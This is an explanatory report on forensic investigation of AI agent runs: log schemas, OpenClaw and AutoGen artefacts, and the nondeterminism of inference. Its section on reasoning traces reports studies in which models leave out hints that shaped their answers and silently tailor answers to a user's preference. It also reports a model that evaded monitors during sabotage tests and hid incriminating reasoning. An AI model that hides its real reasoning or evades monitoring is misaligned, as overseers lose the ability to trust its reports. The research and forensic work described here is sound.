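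| Delegation provenance | Which other agent passed on the task, with what authority, and the matching event in that agent's log | None |

The recorder also gives the event a sequence number, a time and its place in the hash chain.

The first, fourth and fifth fields are separate because faults can occur between them, even though they look repetitive when everything works. If the intent had been to write £1,740 and the command contained £7,140, the fault would be in the software between the model and the spreadsheet. Here both contain £7,140, so the model proposed the wrong amount. The examiner still needs the entry for call 175 to find out why. If that call returned a picture of the invoice, the model probably misread it. If it returned text that already contained £7,140, the text-recognition software made the mistake and the model copied it.

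These fields would also help explain the double entry, which an intact hash chain can't do. Suppose the spreadsheet saved £5,400 but took too long to confirm it, and the agent wrote the amount again in the next row. The first event would contain the timeout error, and both events would list the same scan as their source. An examiner could find every such pair by searching for scans that led to more than one write.

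The approval field matters most for the email because it was the only action in the run that nobody could undo. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the particular action, since a name in a text field is weak evidence of approval. A record of what the approver saw can be just as important. If the employee clicked "approve" on a message that showed only the total of £418,260, her approval is no evidence that anyone checked the individual amounts.

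The schema deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning traces vary between providers and versions and raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging them. The eight definitions also omit the model's version, sampling settings and seed, and they have no separate field for the employee's original instruction. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't discuss these omissions. An operator who adopts the schema should add all four items.

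Context provenance is the hardest field to fill in properly. The entry above lists scan 88 and call 175, but by then the context window may also contain the 87 earlier invoices. If invoice 87 was for £7,140, the model may have repeated that amount by mistake. The logging software can list what it put in the context window, but it cannot determine which part led to the answer. The safest record is therefore the entire context window, though ordinary agents don't necessarily save it.

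### What OpenClaw leaves behind

OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. It connects a language model to messaging apps such as Telegram, and it can run commands, send emails and control a web browser. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) studied what an examiner could recover from a computer that had run it.

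Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to see where it might store data. They then installed it on a virtual machine and carried out a series of actions, saving an image of the whole disk after each one. They used a separate program to compare each image with the one before and list the files that were new, missing, renamed or different. They filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed in. Because they knew which actions they had carried out, they could work out what each trace meant. Examiners can now look for the same traces on a seized machine whose history they don't know.

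The most useful files were the session transcripts, which contain one event per line. When the model requests a tool, one line records the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier for the call. A later line repeats the identifier and records the output, the time and whether there was an error. An examiner could therefore pair each of the 401 requests in the invoice run with its result, and a retry would appear as an extra pair. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so an examiner may still find it.

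OpenClaw also writes separate runtime logs, which contain the same identifiers. If a call appears in those logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript. This comparison may be possible only briefly, because OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours whenever its logger starts or its logging settings change. In the invoice dispute, the bookkeeper found the discrepancy months later, when the relevant logs could already have been deleted.

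Transcripts can mislead an examiner about who said or saw what. An OpenClaw agent can start a subagent, a temporary helper that works on part of a task, and the subagent's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from the "user". An examiner who reads only that file might attribute them to a person. The main agent's transcript records the handover, so checking it can correct the mistake. OpenClaw also keeps a small register of subagents, but by default it clears the entries after an hour at most. With some models, the user sees only the final answer, while the transcript also contains the intermediate text. An intermediate line such as "the second digit is unclear" would therefore not show that the user was warned.

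### The missing context window

The most serious gap Gruber and Hilgert found is that OpenClaw does not save the context windows it assembles for the model. It builds each one from fixed instructions, the conversation, descriptions of the available tools, and files where the agent keeps notes about its user and past work. All of these can change between the incident and the examination.

An examiner can piece some of it together. OpenClaw sometimes keeps a list of the files it inserted, with the number of characters from each, but the list may be missing or describe only the latest state. If the agent read or edited a file, the transcript contains that text, so an examiner can recover older versions. Backups of the settings file show roughly which model and permissions applied at a given date. In long sessions, OpenClaw replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, and the transcript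 marks where this happened.

None of this helps if a person changed a file directly. Suppose that in March the agent's notes listed the price of a standard delivery from one supplier as £7,140, and the agent entered that price instead of the £1,740 on the scanned invoice. In April an employee noticed that the note was wrong and deleted it in a text editor. An examiner in November might see that the file had changed, but not what it used to contain, and would probably conclude that the model had misread the invoice. The firm would then look for a better model instead of checking its agent's notes.

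The study covers one version of OpenClaw on one operating system. Gruber and Hilgert left out the computer's working memory and network traffic, and they didn't test how long the traces survive. The same request did not always leave the same traces. The software was also changing quickly, so their list of file locations may soon be out of date, but the gap in the context record will remain until somebody changes the software to save the missing context.

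### AutoGen and ZeroClaw

OpenClaw's transcripts are better than the records some other agent software leaves. *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2024) examined AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents. It found strong signs on the disk and network that somebody had used AutoGen, but little outside working memory that would help attribute actions to anyone.

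Gruber and Hilgert sorted their own finds into five groups and then did the same with the ones from the AutoGen study.

| Group | OpenClaw | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning text or summaries, if the provider returns them | None |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, permissions, persona files, credentials | Agent definitions, instructions and model settings in the source code |
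| Knowledge | Notes, user profile, searchable database | Conversation in working memory only |
| Communication | Messages and uploaded files | Encrypted traffic to OpenAI |
| Actions | Paired tool calls and results, scheduled tasks, subagent records | No structured log of tool calls |

If the building firm had used AutoGen in this form, an examiner could probably prove that the agent ran and which instructions it had, but not what it wrote in row 88. The comparison is a little unfair, because Walker and colleagues did not look for reasoning traces or structured action records as separate kinds of evidence. But AutoGen's developers had been phasing out its runtime logging since version 0.2, so there may have been little to find.

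Software can also have a logging system that much of its own code doesn't use. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) analysed ZeroClaw, another open-source agent framework. ZeroClaw had a component for reporting events in a structured form, but 68 of its 200 source files bypassed it and wrote log messages directly. Code dealing with human approval appeared in 17 files, only one of them in the module meant for it. The framework had no structured audit trail of the agent's actions.

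Yu counted files by searching for particular terms, so the figure of 68 includes messages that have nothing to do with the agent's actions. He also proposes his own method of organising such code as the remedy. Still, the scattering makes gaps likely, because a programmer who adds a new tool has to remember to log it. This is a good reason to record tool calls at the one point they all pass through, as the Agent Flight Recorder does.

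### The Singapore guidance and OpenTelemetry

The fullest international guidance so far is in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which followed a meeting of AI researchers, companies and government institutes in May. Its companion report on managing agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability as one of ten principles. Authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards.

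The report divides the work of logging between the developers who build an agent and the deployers who use it. Developers should record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. Deployers, such as the building firm, should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs and set up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them has to keep the records consistent. The report also endorses OpenAI's idea of an action ledger, which lets users check what the agent did without approving every step.

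The guidance recommends recording more than the eight-field schema includes. Bengio and colleagues want the reasoning traces to cover how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude reasoning altogether, and SWGIT would let an examiner leave out rejected approaches. Recording the traces takes little effort where the provider allows it, and examiners can use them to decide where to look, but whether they are reliable is a separate question.

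The guidance is not binding and does not specify a log format or retention period. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act is binding but also general. According to Bengio and colleagues, it requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An invoice agent would not necessarily count as high-risk.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its operations, provides the nearest thing to a common format. Programmers mostly use it to find faults and slow steps. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model, and related OpenTelemetry documents cover agents and tools. The shared field names make logs easier to compare. The monitoring company OpenObserve lists separate fields for the model requested and the model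 named in the response. If the building firm had asked for one version and the provider had reported another, an examiner could see the mismatch at once, though both names would still be unverified.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* has the status "Development" and tells makers of existing logging tools not to switch to newer versions by default, so two programs may use different names for the same thing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that the conventions' core concepts had settled but that there was no public timetable for a stable version. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, later described the conventions as still in development and advised companies to adopt them while keeping track of versions.

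A more important limitation for an examiner is that prompts and responses are not recorded by default. OpenObserve explains that they routinely contain personal data, so the operator has to turn recording on. The default log for scan 88 could show which model answered, how long it took and how many tokens it used, without showing that the answer was £7,140. That is enough for an engineer investigating a slow system, but it would be useless in this dispute.

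### How much to keep

Storage is the weakest reason for leaving things out. Suppose the employee's instruction and the text that each call adds take up 2 kilobytes apiece, and the agent keeps everything in its context window. The window for call n then holds n pieces of text, and a complete copy for each of the 401 calls would take

2 × (1 + 2 + … + 401) = 2 × 80,601 = 161,202 kilobytes,

or about 161 megabytes. Nearly all of that is repetition. The firm could save each piece once, which takes about 0.8 megabytes, and note which pieces were in the window for each call and in what order. Pictures would take more space, but the firm has to keep the scans anyway. Even the wasteful version would fit on any modern phone, although the saving becomes important for a company running millions of such jobs.

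Privacy is a better reason to limit what the log contains. The invoices contain names, addresses and perhaps bank details, and a complete log duplicates them all. Bengio and colleagues relay a warning from Google that logs become a target for attackers and need their own protection. In OpenClaw, the folder with the transcripts also contains passwords and keys for the model provider and the messaging accounts, so an examiner who copies it may be able to read the user's messages or send new ones.

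Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event under its own key, so that the operator can disclose some events without the rest. But the software derives those keys from a single key for each epoch, so a court that obtained an epoch key could read every event in that epoch. Deletion is also harder, because anyone with the epoch key can derive an event's key again after the operator destroys it. The operator therefore has to replace or destroy the epoch key as well.

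The firm could instead keep only hashes, as Sharif's draft requires for inputs and outputs. Hashes are enough for the scans, which are still in the firm's files. The model's reply and any text recognised from a scan may exist only in the log, so the firm has to keep them in full. It should also keep the full text of the agent's notes as they stood at the time of the run.

A complete log also takes a long time to read. At half a minute per entry, an examiner would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to read the 401 entries of the invoice run. She could probably check the spreadsheet against the 200 scans faster, so it makes sense to do that first. Once she knows that row 88 is wrong, she needs only the entries for calls 175 and 176 and the context window that went with them.

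This shortcut doesn't work for questions about the agent's conduct, such as whether it emailed anyone else, because there are no originals to compare. The examiner has to search the whole log, and structured fields again save time. When Bindschaedler and colleagues asked whether another agent had delegated a destructive action, searching the plain log for "delegation" returned 13 events, only one of them relevant. In the structured log, a field in the event identified the earlier event that had led to it.

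## Whether a model's stated reasoning can serve as examiner's notes

The log entries for calls 175 and 176 can show that the model wrote £7,140 after opening scan 88, but not why it chose that amount. Under ISO/IEC's justifiability requirement, a human examiner must be able to explain such a choice.

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer or call a tool. The trace reads like someone thinking aloud, and it looks like an explanation. Gruber and Hilgert found such traces in OpenClaw's transcripts and consider them the closest available approximation to an agent's intent. If the trace before call 176 contained the line "the usual price is £7,140, so the scan must be smudged", an examiner would go straight to the agent's notes on suppliers.

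That only helps if the text reflects what produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines it as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the model's real reasoning mechanisms. Those mechanisms are hard to read directly, so most tests examine the model's behavior instead.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test a model's stated reasoning by planting a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran the best-known version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint and multiple-choice questions from two standard benchmarks. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young summarises their results and applies much the same design to 12 models with public weights.

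The model first answers a question without a hint, say with B. It then gets the same question with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, Young counts the answer as influenced. A second model reads the trace and judges whether the trace acknowledges that the answer depended on the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers with such an acknowledgement. Questions where the hint had no effect don't count, because there was nothing to acknowledge.

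In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length does not indicate that an explanation is faithful. When reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, had taught the model to exploit the hints, the model acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

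Young's rates are higher. His hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases, or 69.7%. The models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and size explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered too:

| Content of the hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
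| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The first row should worry anyone investigating an agent, because agents often work from notes about what they did before.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result. He suggests that the difference comes from blunter hints, a possible change in the model and a judge that accepted more as an acknowledgement. With a method that began with a keyword search, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. A trace can easily mention a professor without admitting that the professor's opinion determined the answer.

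Chance is another problem, since a model that changes its answer for an unrelated reason will sometimes choose the hinted option. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmark questions, without artificial hints. Models trained to reason before answering were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

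### Influences that arrive through tools

Young put his hints next to the question. In the invoice run, a misleading price would more likely have come from a file the agent opened. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the location of a hint matters on 15 models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

Each of Gema and colleagues' scenarios involved a two-sided issue, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model received evidence of which side the user preferred. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, with the same wording in both places. It was also either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. Among the answers that took the user's side, the researchers counted how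 many reasoning traces recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

For all 15 models, traces recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when the model had to infer the preference. Part of the gap with tools may be coincidence. With only two sides, some answers would have matched the user's preference anyway, so there was no decision to record. If models attend less to tool results, these chance matches make up a larger share of all matches.

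Telling the models to be more open did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues instructed them to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. The difference in openness about tool results and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because the traces became less open about the user's message.

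The researchers also measured how much a trace adds for a reader who already has the inputs and the answer. GPT-5.6-Luna, acting as a monitor, scored transcripts for signs of tailoring. Its accuracy is the probability that it scores a transcript with tailoring higher than one without, so 0.5 is guessing. With the traces included, its accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.73. The traces accounted for only 0.01 to 0.02 of this when the preference was in the user's message, and for no detectable amount when it came through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained a little from the traces in every condition. Opinions are harder to judge than invoices, but the traces still added little for a record that is supposed to explain the answer.

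### Short and long reasoning

Reasoning traces are more informative when the model can't do the task without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well. For example, a model that adds up 200 invoice amounts without a calculator has to keep a running total somewhere. If it writes the total after each invoice, later steps depend on that text, and an examiner can check every line.

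Reading one amount from a scan needs no such steps. The model may settle on £7,140 at once, in which case nothing it writes afterwards affects the amount. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. The trace is therefore likely to be least useful for the single misread digit that the client's expert most wants explained. Even a completely accurate trace could not record a misreading that the model never detected, just as a person's notes could not record a mistake the person never noticed.

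OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so longer outputs were not generally exempt.

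Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, which no building firm would do. But the tests do show that a newer model's reasoning trace can reveal less than an older one's, so an examiner shouldn't apply a faithfulness rate measured on a previous version.

Raising a model's reasoning effort does not reliably reduce the share of answers that silently follow the user's preference. When Gema and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's effort from medium to high, that share fell by between 5 and 12 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no detectable change between its two settings.

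### Summaries and encrypted traces

Often the examiner won't have the trace, because OpenClaw can save only what the model's provider returns. Gruber and Hilgert found that some models return the full text. The providers of Claude and Gemini return a summary and an encrypted block that represents the model's internal reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert describe a trend toward this during 2025 and also cite OpenAI's documentation.

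A summary can still be useful, and they found the ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful and comprehensive. But a summary removes the exact wording, and with it details such as a passing doubt about the second digit. It also makes omissions ambiguous. If the summary of the reasoning before call 176 doesn't mention a supplier's price list, the list may have been missing from the trace or only from the summary. Young tested models with public weights, as did Gema and colleagues, so an examiner can't use their rates to judge how faithful a proprietary model's summary is.

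The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning trace. In a rough keyword count by Young, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of traces and no answers mentioned it. A firm that keeps only the answers loses most of the model's acknowledgements of the hint.

The firm can store the encrypted block with a hash, which it could later use to show that nobody had replaced the block. But the firm can't read the block, and Gruber and Hilgert regard reconstructing the reasoning from such blocks as an unsolved problem. Keeping the block costs little, and a court might order the provider to decrypt it, if the provider still can.

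### Whether to log the trace

The Singapore guidance and the Agent Flight Recorder design differ on logging reasoning traces. Bindschaedler and colleagues object to logging them because of concerns about stability, privacy and contracts, not faithfulness.

The stability objection is weak in a dispute about a single run. An examiner wants the trace that preceded call 176 in March, and it doesn't matter that another run would have produced different text. Instability is a better argument against automatic checks that depend on the wording of traces. Privacy is a serious concern, because a trace may repeat bank details or speculate about a customer, but the recorder can already encrypt each event and could encrypt traces the same way. The contractual objection is the strongest, since a firm that has agreed not to log traces can't solve the problem with better software.

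If the contract allows it, the firm should keep the trace in a separate encrypted file and put only its hash in the event log. The record of actions is then complete without the trace, and an examiner who gets access to the trace can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. The firm should label the trace as model-generated text so that nobody later mistakes it for a finding.

### Human notes and cross-examination

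A defender of reasoning traces could reply that people rationalise too. An examiner who expects to see a particular number plate might try several filters, keep the one that makes that plate clearest and write "reduced noise" in her notes. The note is accurate, but it leaves out why she chose that filter.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether several older models stayed faithful to source documents. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's traces on one set of documents, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. Such reasoning looks responsible unless the reader also has the original instruction and can see that the model replaced the task. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning that it had done so. Claude's trace would at least give an examiner something to follow up, if the firm had kept the instruction.

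Human notes are worth more than traces partly because counsel can question the person who wrote them. Counsel can ask the examiner whether she knew the suspect's number plate beforehand and what the other filters showed. She remembers things that aren't in her notes, and she may be prosecuted for perjury if she lies about them.

The client's expert can question the model in November, but it has no memory of the March run beyond the records it is given. It will write a new explanation from those records, and it faces no penalty if the explanation is wrong. The answer may suggest a possibility the expert missed, but it isn't testimony about what happened.

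An expert can run one test on a model that would be impossible with a person. If the firm saved the context window, the expert can have the model reread scan 88 several times with the price list and several times without it. This is the planted-hint experiment in reverse. If £7,140 appears only when the list is present, the list probably caused the error, even if the original trace contains no mention of it.

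### What an examiner can do with a trace

What a trace includes is generally more useful than what it leaves out. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 50% chance that the price list influenced the amount, and then finds no mention of the list in the trace. Assume for simplicity that the model never mentions a list that had no influence. If it acknowledges real influences at Young's average rate of 69.7%, it stays silent about 30.3% of them, and the probability that the list mattered falls to

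0.303 / (0.303 + 1) ≈ 23%.

At the 25% rate that Chen and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the probability falls only to 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%. Neither rate comes from invoices, but the calculation shows why you can't rule out an influence just because the trace doesn't mention it.

A source or step mentioned in the trace is a good lead, and the expert can usually check it. If the trace refers to a price list, the log should show an earlier tool call that opened the list, or the saved context window should contain a copy. If the trace contains "I have checked the total against the scans", the log should show the agent reopening the scans after it filled in the last row. If there are no such calls and the scans were no longer in the context window, the expert should conclude that the check didn't happen.

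The same caution applies to an examiner who uses a model on evidence. She can attach the trace to her notes, but she still has to write down in her own words why she used the model and why she accepted its output, because she is the one counsel will question.

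## Why the same request can give different results

The client's expert may have the model reread scan 88 ten times and get £7,140 on some runs and £1,740 on others, even if she supplies the same context window each time. Some of this variation comes from deliberate randomness, which she can switch off or make repeatable with a seed. The rest comes from how computers round numbers when they add them, which she can control only if she controls the machine.

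### Sampling and seeds

For each token it writes, a model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the first digit on scan 88 has only two plausible tokens, "7" with a logit of 2 and "1" with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. At 0.5 they are 0.88 and 0.12, so a lower temperature makes the more likely token even more likely. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest logit.

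At any other temperature, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. With the first pair of probabilities, it writes "7" if the number is below 0.73 and "1" otherwise. The same seed should give the same draws.

On a busy server, the usual sampling function can give the same request different random draws when the server groups it with different requests. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, avoids this by computing the random element from a hash of each request's own seed, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains.

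Even with a fixed seed, the result can change, because the seed fixes only the random draw and not the probabilities. If the draw is 0.7310 and the probability of "7" falls from 0.7311 to 0.7309, the digit changes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured such shifts by running the same questions on four models alongside varying sets of other questions. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 moved much less. A model's reading of a digit is therefore unlikely to change if the digit is clearly printed, but it might if the digit is smudged.

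Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how much the output would vary between runs. If the building firm's provider returns these probabilities, the firm should save them. The expert could use them to see that another first digit was almost as likely as the 7 in £7,140, which the spreadsheet can't show.

### Rounding and the order of addition

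At a temperature of zero, the model doesn't choose tokens at random, but its output can still vary because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition. The order in which numbers are added can therefore change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, adding each 4 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 12, and the total of 1,012 rounds to 1,010.

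- From left to right, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The other two 4s disappear in the same way, and the total is 1,000.
- In pairs, 1,000 + 4 again rounds to 1,000, but 4 + 4 = 8. Then 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The exact answer is 1,012. Real formats keep more or fewer digits, but the effect is the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different totals.

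The order of addition can change with the number of requests other customers are sending. Models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which contain many cores, and a server processes several requests together in a batch to keep those cores busy. In a large batch, each core can work through a whole sum from left to right. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between cores and then combines the parts, much like adding in pairs. The amount of traffic on the server can therefore determine whether the total is 1,000 or 1,010, even though no data passes from one customer's request to another's.

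Serving software is batch-invariant if it gives bit-identical results for a request regardless of what other requests are in the batch. Most serving software isn't by default. Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero. The company rejects the more common explanation, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got the same bits every time.

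The same question can get different answers even at a temperature of zero with nothing else in the batch. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports this from repeated runs on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. In one comparison, the logit of a token at step 280 dropped from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead. That is the smallest possible change at this size in bfloat16, the number format the model was using. The researchers traced the problem to one of NVIDIA's software routines, and all the repeated runs matched after they disabled it.

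Such flips are rare for any one token, but their effects last because each new token depends on the ones before it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers generated alone with answers generated in changing batches. The first few hundred tokens were often the same, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

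Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

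The researchers then switched to batch-invariant routines, which always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers in its normal mode and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. An improved attention routine, which relates each token to earlier ones, cut this to 42 seconds, about 62% longer than normal.

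Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, so this difference is harmless. But in other cases the change affects what an agent does. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests that required it to call a function in other software, and for two of them, the call changed with the shape of the batch.

Image generators have the same weakness. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six text-to-image models, keeping the prompt and seed fixed. Repeating a run exactly, including the batch, produced the same picture bit for bit, but generating the picture in a batch instead of alone nearly always changed it, though one model was unaffected in two of its three number formats. For Emu3.5, none of 100 pictures matched, and their average structural similarity was about 0.6, where 1 means identical.

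Most of the changed pictures were equally good responses to the prompt, but some that contained digits or counters were visibly worse. Conde and colleagues did not test enhancing existing photographs, but the degraded digits should worry anyone who uses a generative model to sharpen a number plate.

### Deterministic modes

The two main open-source programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer a mode based on batch-invariant routines, but neither turns it on by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta and lists the models its developers have tested it on, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, as well as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. SGLang's mode, documented in *Deterministic Inference*, uses a seed of 42 unless the user chooses another.

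When SGLang introduced its mode for repeatable answers, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster attention routines and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown can be larger when only one customer wants repeatable answers. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and throughput fell to about 415 tokens per second.

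This overhead depends partly on engineering. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant routines that the Chinese developer built into both training and serving, with what it calls minimal overhead. The developer had to write these routines specially, which most companies that run models are unlikely to do.

### What the deterministic modes miss

Servers change more than batch size between runs, so *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism for the whole system. A system is deterministic if any two runs with the same configuration, prompt and initial sampler state (including the seed) produce bit-identical logits and the same tokens at every position both have reached.

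They tested vLLM and SGLang against this definition by changing one thing at a time. The table shows how many pairs of logits matched for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Both existing modes used the same attention routine, FlashAttention 3. Vosti is the researchers' own system.

| What changed between runs | vLLM, batch-invariant | SGLang, deterministic | Vosti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and order of the batch | 193 of 296 | 206 of 296 | 296 of 296 |
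| How the server divided a long prompt | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Writing the answer, or reading it back as input | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 384 of 384 |
| Reusing stored results from an earlier request | 11 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

The third row matters to an examiner who has only a saved transcript. The quickest way to check each token is to feed the whole text back in, which makes the server use a different calculation from the one it used to write the answer. The fourth row matters for agents because an agent sends the same growing context window again and again, so its server can reuse stored results that an examiner's server won't have when she starts afresh.

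The results were much better for Llama 3.1 8B. vLLM's mode matched every pair, and so did SGLang's with FlashAttention 3. With another attention routine, SGLang matched only 3 of the 384 pairs in the third test. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so the list is worth checking before anyone relies on the mode. Qin and colleagues also note that the mismatches are not necessarily bugs. They compared logits, and most small differences in logits do not change the text.

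Vosti performs the same sequence of calculations for each token position whatever the load, and reuses stored results only if the earlier text matches exactly. A computer-checked proof covers the scheduling and storage. It shows, one token at a time, that two runs with the same text so far get the same logits and choose the same next token, so their text stays the same. A separate program checks that the GPU routines perform the same operations in the same order. The proof still assumes that the compiler and chip work as expected.

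Vosti also passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the normal modes of both programs. It guarantees that results repeat, but not that they are accurate. Qin and colleagues note that a system that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition.

### Protecting only some requests

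Three other systems from 2026 try to reduce the slowdown by avoiding batch-invariant routines for most of the work. One of them, LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, generates the answer in normal batches and then checks the tokens in groups of fixed size, which keeps the order of additions the same in every check. If a token fails, the server replaces it with the checked one, discards what came after and continues from there. The server does this extra work only for customers who ask for repeatable answers. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the normal 931. When every request needed a repeatable answer, the server redid at most 11% of the tokens. The tests used a single model with 8 billion parameters.

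*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the batch the same size instead. Its server processes each prompt separately, then generates the answers in a batch with exactly 256 places, filling empty places with dummy tokens. CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits long jobs with many simultaneous requests. With only one request, most of the computation goes into dummy tokens, and CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 places.

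Zhao and colleagues support their guarantee with a mathematical argument, but their reported test ran 32 prompts on each of three models and generated only up to eight tokens per prompt. In the Feynman experiment, the first difference appeared at token 103, so an eight-token test would have missed it. However, they also compared the probabilities of the chosen tokens, which is more sensitive than comparing text.

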